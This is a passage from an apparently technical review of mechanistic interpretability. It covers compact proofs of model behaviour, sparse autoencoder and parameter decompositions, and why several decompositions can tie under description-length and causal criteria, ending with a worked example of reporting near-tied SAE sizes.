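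Brute force runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. A cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, and its length grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (here 64, for the numbers 0 to 63). For the sequence 12, 40, 7, 25, it checks simpler sequences such as 12, 40, 12, 25 and 7, 40, 7, 25, which have the same largest and last numbers. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on all the simpler sequences, it is right on the original. Sub-cubic proofs save more work by grouping numbers well below the largest and assuming the worst case for each group.

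| Proof strategy | Operations, approximately | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without a better bound for sums | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cheaper treatment of attention | 2 million | 31.6% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof further lowers the proven accuracy much more, to near zero for some of the shortest strategies.

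Some evidence also suggests that the bounds track faithfulness. Several sub-cubic proofs replace the matrix that determines attention with a rank-one approximation, which treats attention as depending only on the size of a number. In networks where the true matrix was closer to rank one, proofs of the same length tended to give higher bounds.

This approach would rule out the experts and their remainder. A proof has to be about the actual weights, so replacing them with an unrelated expert would also require bounding the difference between the two networks. That difference would be large, which would make the guarantee useless.

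A weak bound is harder to interpret, because it can mean that the explanation is wrong or incomplete, or that nobody has found a good way to use it. In the table, a better inequality for sums doubled the proven accuracy with a proof of about the same length. The explanation suggested where to use the inequality, but the improvement also depended on the skill of the person writing the proof.

The worst-case assumption is a problem here, as it is for VPD. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a pessimal ablation, which gives everything the explanation leaves out its most damaging values. Removing the part of attention that depends on a number's position left accuracy at about 99.9%, but a proof must allow for the most harm that part could do. When they simplified each of the matrices that multiply to determine attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one,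 and the bound became trivial. They suggest that guarantees about typical errors might work better.

Later work has used proofs to compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) converts two explanations of a family of small networks into proofs, its own and an earlier one. The new explanation gives shorter proofs of higher bounds. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to MLP layers, aiming for proofs whose length grows only in proportion to the number of weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as a way to evaluate any causal explanation, whatever method produced it.

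For learned dictionaries, the nearest attempt at a proof is *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026). A crosscoder is like an SAE but uses one set of latents to reconstruct several layers at once. In principle, a general procedure can turn any crosscoder into a proof, without anyone writing one by hand for each network. At each layer, the proof multiplies the error so far by the most that the layer could amplify it, then adds the new error made there. If each layer could triple an error, the bound on an initial error of 0.01 would exceed 590 after ten layers. The resulting bounds are vacuous for whole models but not within a single MLP layer.

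Part of the new error at each MLP layer comes from latents that act on the same neuron. The simplest version of the proof assumes that only the strongest latent at each neuron matters, but in a small language model that latent supplied only about 30% of the total input from latents on average. A training penalty on the other latents raised the share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest latent at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance at that layer, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

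## Checking whether the best-scoring decomposition is the only one

A decomposition can pass every causal test and still have equally good rivals that nobody has found. The usual way to look for them is to run the method again, from a different random start or with a larger dictionary, and compare the parts. If the parts differ, there are three possible reasons:

- Tied optima: the criterion has several best answers, and the runs found different ones.
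- A missed optimum: at least one run stopped at an answer that isn't the best.
- A moved optimum: the runs used different codes, tolerances, dictionary sizes or texts, so the best answer itself changed.

The decomposition is unidentifiable only when different decompositions tie for the optimum. Suppose two runs return dictionaries with total lengths of 1,000 and 1,040 bits in the same code. The run that returned the longer dictionary missed the optimum. If both lengths are 1,000 bits, the dictionaries tie, but a 950-bit dictionary that neither run found may exist. Repeated runs can therefore prove that training missed the optimum, but proving a tie at the optimum takes an exhaustive search or a mathematical argument.

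*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly distinguishes estimation error, which includes variation between seeds and datasets, from non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit equally well. Estimating the uncertainty better doesn't by itself remove non-identifiability.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues compared their SAEs by stitching, which adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so the researchers replace the latent's counterparts in the smaller SAE with it instead of adding it alongside them.

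Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified each latent in the larger SAE by its cosine similarity to the nearest latent in the smaller one. For GPT-2 Small, they treated any latent below 0.7 as new. Of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest SAE, 657 had no counterpart in the smallest, which has 768. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it is active, the smaller SAE's squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller SAE's errors therefore come at least partly from missing features, not only from describing the same features coarsely.

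Many of the remaining latents were narrower versions of a latent in the smaller SAE. Others resembled several of that SAE's latents at once, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". To test whether such latents divide into simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the dictionary directions of another SAE. It described each of 49,152 latents with about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E, among others.

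These decompositions are somewhat interpretable. A language model given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which supports the view that large dictionaries partly recombine the contents of small ones.

But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. That is far more than chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random direction in 768 dimensions. The unexplained part probably includes whatever is specific to Einstein, because a famous German scientist whose name starts with E could be someone else. The result therefore shows that many latents share structure, but not that they are only combinations.

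Stitching and meta-SAEs mainly detect how the best dictionary changes when the researcher changes the dictionary size. They don't establish whether there is a single best dictionary of any given size. They are evidence against one size being right for every purpose, because the small dictionaries were incomplete and the large ones contained latents that could be decomposed further.

Description length could in principle determine the size, but the result depends on the error tolerance. The table shows totals for four of the eight SAEs, calculated using the approximate bound from Ayonrinde and colleagues with 7 bits per activation. If an SAE's error exceeds the tolerance, its total includes an estimate of the bits needed to correct it, assuming bell-shaped errors. The totals exclude the bits needed to describe the dictionaries.

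| Latents | L0 | Squared error | Bits per token, tolerance 2.72 | Bits per token, tolerance 1.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 | 1,066 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 858 | 1,056 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 958 | 991 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 1,035 | 1,035 |

At the loose tolerance, the smallest SAE has by far the shortest description, although a large SAE trained to be sparser might do better. At the strict tolerance, the SAE with 49,152 latents has the shortest description, but the description lengths of all eight SAEs are within 8% of one another, so a slightly different code could easily give an SAE of another size the shortest description.

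### Repeating the training at one size

Training runs with the same size, data and code have the same best-scoring decompositions, so a change in the optimum can't explain differences between their results. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) finds such differences between SAEs trained from different random seeds. They could arise because several decompositions tie for the best score or because training doesn't reach the best one.

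Imperfect training may explain why SAEs trained with different seeds differ. On the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, most types of SAE fell far short of recovering the true dictionary. Two such SAEs could easily differ even if a single dictionary scored best. Seed dependence is therefore good evidence against treating one trained SAE as the network's list of features, but only weak evidence that no unique best dictionary exists.

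Bushnaq and colleagues argue that feature splitting should not occur in parameter decomposition, because their causal test lets a researcher remove unneeded parts in any combination. For example, suppose a network has one mechanism, M, that handles both digits and letters. A decomposition might list one copy of M for digits and another for letters. The two copies add up to 2M, so the decomposition also needs a part equal to −M to recover the original weights.

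If a researcher removes the letter copy on a digit and keeps the rest, the total is M − M = 0 and the mechanism is gone. The letter copy therefore counts as important on digits too, although this decomposition implies that only the digit copy matters there, so splitting the mechanism gains nothing. A transcoder lacks this safeguard because its latents don't have to add up to anything fixed.

The argument rules out duplicate copies of a mechanism, but not cutting one mechanism into pieces that read from different directions, which VPD's frequency penalty can encourage. In practice, VPD split much less than transcoders did, but its runs generally found rather different subcomponents, even though the number of living ones hardly changed. This could mean that many equally good sets of about the same size exist, or that each run stopped at a different imperfect decomposition, and the comparison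 doesn't show which is true.

### Two descriptions of one activation vector

Even a fixed dictionary can describe the same activations in more than one way. Take three directions in a plane:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1), f₃ = f₂ − f₁ = (−1, 1)

The vector (1, 1) equals both f₁ + f₂ and 2f₁ + f₃. Both descriptions are exact and use two latents, so we can't use reconstruction error or L0 to choose between them. If f₂ and f₃ have unrelated labels, the two descriptions explain the same vector in unrelated ways. Accepting whichever description the SAE's encoder produces can make the explanation depend on the encoder, because another encoder trained for the same dictionary might produce the other.

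Description length can break the tie. Suppose that when f₁ is active, it has strength 1 with probability 1/2 and strength 2 with probability 1/8. Encoding its strength takes 1 bit in the first description and 3 bits in the second. If f₂ and f₃ are equally common and their strengths equally predictable, f₁ + f₂ is 2 bits shorter.

This works only because other inputs have already established how common each strength is. Suppose instead that these three latents are used only for (1, 1), and that one encoder always chooses f₁ + f₂ while another always chooses 2f₁ + f₃. Both encoders use two latents equally often, each at a fixed strength. The two descriptions therefore have the same entropy, because entropy depends only on how often values occur. MDL breaks many ties that L0 leaves, but it does not guarantee a unique answer.

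### Searching every circuit in a small network

An exhaustive search checks every candidate, so it finds the best score and any candidates that tie for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) ran such searches on networks small enough to allow it. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

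They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections that still compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85 with zero error. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, which is often ambiguous. If a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 1 when both are, a cut-off between 0 and 0.5 makes it an OR gate, while one between 0.5 and 1 makes it an AND gate. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

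Starting from the algorithm gave a similar result. There are 56 ways to build XOR from AND, OR and negation within the depth the researchers allowed. They tested two of these with interchange interventions and found 159 places in the network where one or the other fitted perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations across many trained networks rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect algorithm placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once lowered the counts, up to about four gates, probably because the network had less spare capacity.

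Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

These ties are real, but the criteria are permissive. XOR has only four input combinations, apart from some added noise, so many circuits can get them all right. Requiring only zero error also ignores size, so a circuit with an unnecessary connection passes, as does the same circuit without it. Méloux and colleagues respond that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask whether an entirely different explanation should lose because it has one more node.

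Description length would favor the decomposition with one fewer node, since an extra node takes more bits. But the difference would be only a few bits, and a modest change in the encoding can reverse it. The search also considered only neurons as parts. Allowing any direction in activation space to be a part would add candidates, which could increase the number of exact fits but not reduce it.

### Many circuits for one copying task

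*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The main task was copying. A model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five again, and must then predict the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a control that mixed them. In each model, they extracted three circuits for each band and three for the control, 75 in total.

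The search method ACDC tests the connections between attention heads and MLP layers one at a time. It replaces the signal on a connection with the signal from a corrupted input, and removes the connection if the output changes by less than a set threshold.

Repeated extractions from the same band produced circuits that differed a great deal. Circuits from different bands differed only slightly more, though this might suggest that the models process rare and common words differently. The overlap below is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The last column gives a circuit's accuracy on the test data for another extraction from the same band, relative to its accuracy on its own test data.

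| Model size | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Relative accuracy on another extraction's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.990 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.998 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 1.004 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 1.017 |

In the largest model, two circuits for the same kind of input shared well under half of their combined connections but worked equally well. Connections that appeared for only one band did nothing by themselves, but when the researchers added them to the connections common to all five conditions, they improved accuracy on the other bands nearly as much as on the band where they appeared.

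In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions restored at least 99% of the accuracy that the strict common core lacked. Swapping internal activations between bands changed the answer as expected at least 94% of the time. Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits are interchangeable samples of one mechanism. Attention heads find the earlier occurrence of the repeated words and copy what followed it. Most of these heads belong to the common core.

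To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In these models, the circuits differed in both structure and function. For the copying task, the tests could still have missed advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points, or differences inside a single attention head.

This study can't fully separate the three reasons. Each extraction used a new sample of words, so the optimum may have moved a little. ACDC also removes connections greedily, without reconsidering earlier removals, so it can miss the smallest adequate circuit. Keeping only the connections found in most extractions raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, which suggests that single extractions contain a lot of search noise. Redundant routes through the network probably produce real ties as well.

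Méloux and colleagues would count two circuits that run the same algorithm in different places as incompatible explanations, whereas Makou and colleagues count them as one mechanism. The two results are compatible, because there may be only one correct account of what a copying circuit does even when there is more than one valid list of its connections. This is only partly reassuring for a decomposition into parts, because the decomposition provides the list.

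### Two interchangeable pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal network in which two explanations tie exactly. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. An explanation is a list of the nodes that matter, and the test sets all other nodes to 0.

On ordinary inputs, an explanation that names A, one that names B and one that names both all reproduce the network's output. Preferring the smallest explanation rules out the one that names both but leaves the other two. Exchanging A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any criterion that treats A and B alike must give these two explanations the same score. Description length also gives them the same score, unless the code happens to assign A a shorter name than B, which nothing in the network justifies.

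The ablation test that Bushnaq and colleagues use does not break the tie either. When X is 1, the network answers correctly as long as either A or B stays, whatever fraction of the other a researcher removes. The claim that only A matters on this input therefore passes the test, and so does the claim that only B matters.

Intervening on single nodes breaks the tie. Suppose X is 0 and a researcher sets one node to 1:

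| | X = 1 | X = 0 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A named | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B named | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both named | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither named | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the explanation that includes both nodes now matches every column, but it had already been rejected because it is the largest. A researcher who minimises size before running enough interventions can therefore discard the right answer.

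Adding tests of this kind can only shrink the set of explanations that fit exactly. It was obvious in this network which interventions would separate the pathways, but it is less obvious in a language model, where other attention heads can compensate when a researcher removes an important one, and which heads do so may depend on the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes finding the right interventions in that setting as an open problem.

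### When a sparse dictionary is provably unique

When the dictionary is known, it is sometimes possible to prove that each vector has only one sparse description. If each vector is exactly a weighted sum of at most k dictionary directions, and every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others, then each vector has only one such description. Two different descriptions of the same vector would together use at most 2k directions. Subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of those directions that equals zero even though some weights are nonzero, which linear independence rules out.

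The example with f₁, f₂ and f₃ fails this condition. It allows two active latents, so any four directions would have to be linearly independent, but at most two directions in a plane can be.

Guaranteeing a unique solution requires more assumptions when the dictionary must also be learned. Classical theorems generally assume that a particular kind of sparse process produced the data, and give conditions under which the true directions are the only solution, apart from their order and scale. Typically, the data must include enough varied examples of the different combinations of directions.

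Real SAEs could meet the independence condition. The SAEs of Leask and colleagues have about 40 active latents on average, so the condition would apply to sets of about 80 directions, and GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, which is enough for that many directions to be independent. Other requirements are harder to meet because SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately and some inputs activate many more latents than average.

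Some latents also have nearly identical directions. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, assessed hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents contributing most to the total activation tend to be the most redundant in this way. Activation can shift between two such latents with hardly any change in the reconstruction. Even if only one description gives an exact reconstruction, many others may therefore fall within the tolerance.

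*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies what must be true of a dictionary that no small change can improve, when the score is squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. It makes no assumption about how the data arose, and it considers the best possible activations, ignoring the limits of any particular encoder.

For two latents, the condition is fairly simple. Shift and rescale the activation of one latent so that its average is 0 and its lowest value is −1. Let θ be the angle between the two directions. Then

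−cos θ

must lie within the range that the rescaled activation covers while the other latent is off.

Suppose two latents are independent, and each is either on or off and is on for 10% of inputs. The rescaled activation of each latent is −1 when it is off and 9 when it is on. Since −cos θ is between −1 and 1, any angle is allowed. More generally, latents easily meet the condition if switching one off leaves the range of the others unchanged.

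A dictionary might have one latent for animals and another for birds that fires only when the animal latent does. Whenever the animal latent is off, the bird latent is off too, so its rescaled activation is −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two directions must coincide. A dictionary with separate directions for animals and birds therefore can't be optimal under this score, even if the network uses such a hierarchy. The flat dictionary, with latents for birds and for other animals, satisfies the condition, so the best-scoring decomposition depends partly on the choice of criterion.

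More than one dictionary can pass the condition. The toy dictionaries {a, b} and {a, b, c} both pass when A and B occur together on 8% of inputs, so the condition doesn't determine whether the combination should have its own entry.

Dorrell also studied what happens as the dictionary grows. With N activation vectors and at least N(N + 1)/2 entries, the problem can take a convex form, in which training can't get stuck at an answer that is only locally best. For a million vectors, that means about 500 billion entries. In dictionaries this wide, the optimum has a separate entry for each direction in which the data lie. This is close to the memorised dictionary that description length excludes, so an optimum found this way is useless as a decomposition.

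Real SAEs pass Dorrell's conditions on their training data but increasingly fail them on less similar data. A dictionary that fails isn't optimal for that data, but one that passes may not be optimal either, because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The failures on less similar data suggest that the optimal dictionary depends on the text, as it did in the example of news articles and legal documents.

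### Whether mechanisms add in weight space

There is no comparable set of uniqueness theorems behind the parameter decompositions discussed here. They also rest on parameter linearity, which dictionaries don't need. A network with two layers and no nonlinear function between them shows what this assumption involves. Suppose mechanisms P and Q each have a piece in both layers, so that the layers' weights are P₁ + Q₁ and P₂ + Q₂. The network multiplies the two layers together:

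(P₂ + Q₂)(P₁ + Q₁) = P₂P₁ + Q₂Q₁ + P₂Q₁ + Q₂P₁

The mechanisms' weights add up exactly to the network's weights, but the network's behaviour includes two extra terms in which one mechanism acts on the other's output. The mechanisms act separately only if those terms are close to zero on the inputs that matter. Superposition makes this harder to achieve because slightly overlapping directions leak some of each signal into the wrong mechanism.

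The assumption has little direct evidence beyond the toy networks of Braun and colleagues. Bushnaq and colleagues note that APD and its successor SPD were tested mainly on toy models. Other researchers have applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 Small and to a transformer trained on a toy version of the copying task, but no SPD study had measured how well a decomposition withstands adversarial removals.

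VPD's four-layer language model is a larger but indirect test. If its mechanisms added perfectly and VPD had found them, removing any combination of the unused ones would leave the output unchanged. Removing them at random did only moderate damage, but an adversary choosing the removals destroyed the predictions when given enough steps. The damage could mean that mechanisms don't add cleanly in this network, that small interference terms accumulate, or that VPD missed a better decomposition. Distinguishing these explanations would require a language model whose mechanisms were already known by other means.

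## Choosing when several decompositions score about the same

After repeated runs and causal tests, a researcher may still have several decompositions with nearly equal scores. How to interpret this tie depends partly on whether networks contain definite parts, and researchers disagree about that.

### The case for real mechanisms

If a network has definite mechanisms, a tie between decompositions means only that the criterion or the search isn't good enough yet. The best evidence for this view comes from toy networks, where parameter decomposition has recovered mechanisms that researchers knew in advance, even when those mechanisms were spread across several neurons or layers.

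Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that their method is less able to introduce structure that the network doesn't have. A transcoder replaces a layer with a wider one of a different design, which may learn computations that the original layer could not perform. Parameter components only re-express the network's existing weights, and any combination of them gives weights that the same architecture could hold. But this doesn't show that the decomposition is right, because the unrelated expert networks and their remainder also stay within the original architecture.

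The method also assumes that networks are modular, meaning that they don't use all their mechanisms equally on every input. Without modularity, there would be no separable parts to find. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the method also requires the philosophical assumption that true mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

Success on toy networks can't settle that, because researchers chose those networks for having a clear answer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that parameter decomposition has reached models with about 100 million parameters, one to three orders of magnitude smaller than the Gemma 2 models that have public SAEs. No one has used a network with a known answer to test whether parameter decomposition separates a circuit's logic from the interference between overlapping directions.

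Even in toy models, recovering the designer's parts may show only that the method and the designer prefer the same short description. In *41*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Filan asked whether APD finds a ground truth or just the nicest way to split a network, and Lee Sharkey, who worked on both APD and VPD, was undecided. Suppose someone designs a network and then hears an equivalent description that uses more parts. The designer would call the original description better because it is shorter and simpler, but the longer one would still be an explanation.

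*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leaves open whether a true algorithm exists, but argues that anyone claiming to have recovered one needs evidence that singles it out, so the algorithm must be identifiable. Someone who believes in real mechanisms can accept this and look for better experiments. For example, in the network with two interchangeable pathways, intervening on single nodes broke a tie that ordinary inputs could not break.

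Bushnaq and colleagues give some weight to human purposes. They accept a description that omits the slight interference from inactive circuits, even though it is then only mostly faithful, because the omission makes it much shorter and rarely spoils a prediction anyone cares about.

### Choosing for a purpose

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. They argue from biology, where mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuron's firing is a simple step in an explanation of a brain circuit, but it can itself be explained by ion channels opening and closing. Neither level is more real, and which one matters depends on what the scientist wants to know.

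On this view, a small SAE and a large one may describe the same activations at coarser and finer levels, so feature splitting need not be a defect. Williams and colleagues would judge each SAE by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

This fits the advice of Leask and colleagues to choose an SAE's size for the task, such as detecting a concept, removing knowledge or steering the model. In the example with three colours and three shapes, a researcher who wants to suppress "blue" everywhere has to edit one latent in the dictionary of six but three in the dictionary of nine. Changing only how the network treats blue squares is easier with the dictionary of nine, because it has a latent for that combination. However, Leask and colleagues admit that their methods don't show which size suits a given task.

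Researchers can also tailor parameter decomposition to a purpose. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) adapts it to find only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data, which takes much less compute than decomposing the whole model.

The comparison with biology works best when one description explains another, as ion channels explain firing. Tied decompositions don't always explain one another. Méloux and colleagues counted two explanations as incompatible only if they had the same goal and simplified the network in the same way, and they still found thousands of incompatible ones. Different levels or purposes therefore can't explain those ties. They also compare the situation to classical mechanics, where physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

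### Whether any decomposition is simply wrong

Even when the choice of decomposition depends on a purpose, one can test which parts matter for that purpose. Filan and Sharkey discussed the example of a car, whose steering wheel and speedometer are both in use whenever it is moving. Filan worried that APD would therefore treat them as one part. Sharkey answered that it depends on which function of the car one wants to explain. If the function is to get a person from A to B and the driver ignores the speed, removing the speedometer would hardly change the trip. Filan added that a mechanic can also test the speedometer on its own, in a situation where steering doesn't matter.

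The purpose determines which tests are relevant, but not how they turn out. Either the trip changes without the speedometer or it doesn't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this precise by defining an interpretability task as three choices, which are the questions to ask about the network, the explanations to allow, and the measure of error. An explanation's score is then

average error = mean over the questions of D(network's answer, explanation's answer)

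where D measures how far apart two answers are. No set of choices is correct for every purpose, but once someone has made them, finding the best explanation is an "objective inference problem".

How well the lookup table that Bushnaq and colleagues describe, with one component for each training input, performs depends on the questions a researcher asks. Its error is zero if they concern only the network's outputs on those inputs, but it fails badly if they also cover new inputs or the effects of removing parts. A decomposition is wrong regardless of the questions only where it implies something false, for example that removing a certain part leaves the output unchanged when it doesn't. The implication is still false even if the error doesn't matter for the researcher's purpose.

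Asking fewer questions can't break a tie either, because dropping questions never rules out an explanation that fits exactly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that a researcher could still choose the questions, or the list of allowed explanations, so that their preferred explanation is selected. Its only safeguard is to require researchers to report these choices.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a middle way, which is to count a pattern in data as real only if it has a description shorter than a full listing and supports reliable predictions. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) adds that compression is necessary but not sufficient, because the regularity must also persist under the relevant changes to the system. By this standard, the lookup table would not describe a real pattern, but two tied decompositions both could, so the standard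 still doesn't pick one of them. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) applies the idea of real patterns to linguistic structure in brains and networks, and expresses scepticism that research will clearly establish which algorithms are the real ones.

### Compression among other explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from a real case in which two groups published explanations of the same model that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. In their framework, a valid explanation must be about the model itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a causal chain step by step, and make testable predictions. They then compare valid explanations by their virtues, which are qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true.

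The framework would probably reject the lookup table at the first stage, since its components don't correspond to anything inside the network. It helps less in choosing between two SAEs with different latents, because researchers disagree about whether latents are real entities in the model.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count conciseness, or description length, as a form of simplicity, which they consider one of the three most important virtues for choosing between explanations. The others are fruitfulness, which is how well an explanation predicts data that were not available when someone devised it, and being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit improves

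log(probability of the data given E) − complexity of E

If complexity is description length in bits and the logarithm is to base 2, this is the ordinary MDL sum with its sign reversed. An explanation is then hard to vary if no small change would shorten the total description. This test can expose a candidate with needless parts, but it can't break a tie in total length. For example, suppose one explanation takes 100 bits and the data take another 900 given that explanation, while for a second explanation the figures are 120 and 880. Both total 1,000 bits, and both may be hard to vary.

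Fruitfulness can break such a tie because judging it involves new evidence. Suppose a new collection of text, as large as the original, takes 905 bits under the first explanation and 960 under the second. The first explanation is then clearly better, unless the new text differs from the text the researcher wants to explain.

Another virtue, co-explanation, rewards an explanation for connecting observations. It is the log probability of all the data together minus the sum of the log probabilities of the individual observations. If an explanation gives two events a probability of ½ each and implies that they always occur together, their joint probability is ½ instead of ¼, so co-explanation is 1 bit. A code that describes each latent separately does not reward such connections.

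Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework doesn't include a rule for weighing virtues against each other when they conflict. For accuracy and simplicity, they recommend aiming for the best point on the frontier between the two, but they don't say how much accuracy a given gain in simplicity is worth. They mark three virtues as the most important, but that doesn't settle the choice when one candidate is simpler and another is more fruitful.

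Description length does not ensure that an SAE's explanation is unique, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim that it does. In the toy case with features A and B, inverting the latents gave a different dictionary with exactly the same entropy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more cautious about whether SAE explanations are hard to vary. Some latents hardly affect the network's output, so a researcher can adjust them almost freely, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard preventing this as an open problem.

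### What to do about underdetermined mechanisms

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that because SAE features are not a unique decomposition, "as mechanisms, they are underdetermined". They recommend treating the choice of part (neuron, feature or circuit) as a hypothesis to test. Finding promising features doesn't establish that the network's computation is organised in features.

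In one example from neuroscience, an area on each side of a mouse's brain shows activity that predicts a planned movement before the mouse makes it. One side might sustain this activity locally, both sides might do so redundantly, or each might depend on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered soon afterwards. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the time the mouse had to respond. The results suggest that either side can sustain the activity and restore it in the other, a conclusion that required both experiments.

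Hu and colleagues also advise looking for what stays the same across conditions. They cite work in which individual features varied between independently trained SAEs, but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. For example, two latents from one run may span the same plane as two from another even though none of their directions match. A researcher could then report the plane with more confidence than any of the four directions.

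### Reporting a near-tie

Suppose a researcher wants to choose between three sizes of SAE for one layer of a language model. Before scoring them, the researcher states four choices:

- **Candidates:** SAEs with 4,096, 16,384 or 65,536 latents, each trained from five random seeds.
- **Object:** the layer's activations, which have 768 numbers per token, on 100 million tokens of new text.
- **Code:** bits for the set of active latents, for their strengths, and for each token's share of the dictionary at 7 bits per number.
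- **Tolerance:** at most 10% of the variance unexplained.

All 15 SAEs meet the tolerance when the researcher rounds activations to 5 bits. Rounding to 7 bits is also defensible, since Ayonrinde and colleagues did so for GPT-2. The researcher therefore scores every SAE at both precisions. The table gives the bits per token for the middle seed, with the range over all five seeds in brackets.

| Latents | L0 | 5 bits per activation | 7 bits per activation |
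|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 50 (49 to 51) | 635.6 (624 to 647) | 735.6 (722 to 749) |
| 16,384 | 43 (42 to 44) | 642.5 (629 to 656) | 728.5 (713 to 744) |
| 65,536 | 42 (41 to 43) | 715.6 (700 to 731) | 799.6 (782 to 817) |

At 5 bits of precision, the smallest size gives a description 6.9 bits per token shorter than the middle size does. This difference adds up to 690 million bits over the whole text, but it is only about 1% of the description. Changing the seed can change a score by more than that, and at 7 bits the middle size is shorter by 7.1 bits per token, so the researcher should list both sizes as near-ties. The largest size should not be listed with them, because every one of its runs is at least 33 bits per token longer than any run of the other two at the same precision.

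The next step is to find out which parts the ten near-tied SAEs share. The researcher might count a latent as shared if every other run has a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.9 that is active on mostly the same tokens. Suppose 2,900 latents meet this test and make up 36 of the 50 latents active on an average token in the smallest SAEs. The report should give both figures, since even a large number of shared latents could account for little of the activity. For the remaining latents, the researcher can check whether groups of them span the same subspaces across runs.

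Some differences between the decompositions may be superficial. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a formal criterion for when two interpretations are equivalent and relates it to how similar the underlying representations are. A simpler check is to compare what the differing parts predict. If a small SAE has one latent for legal text and a larger one has separate latents for contracts and court rulings, a researcher can edit the activations on each kind of text and see whether later layers respond differently. If they do, the finer split helps predict the network's behaviour; otherwise, the single latent is enough for that purpose.

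Agreement between runs can also come from a bias they share. All ten SAEs have the same architecture and sparsity penalty, so all ten could contain the same misleading "animal" latent that fails to fire on birds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating the analysis on networks with random weights. The researcher could train one SAE of each near-tied size on each of 20 such networks and count the latents each pair shares. A matching pair from the real network would share more latents than every random pair by chance at most 1 time in 21, or just under 5%. Such a result would show that the agreement depends on what the network learned. The researcher would still need to test by ablation whether the network uses the shared latents.
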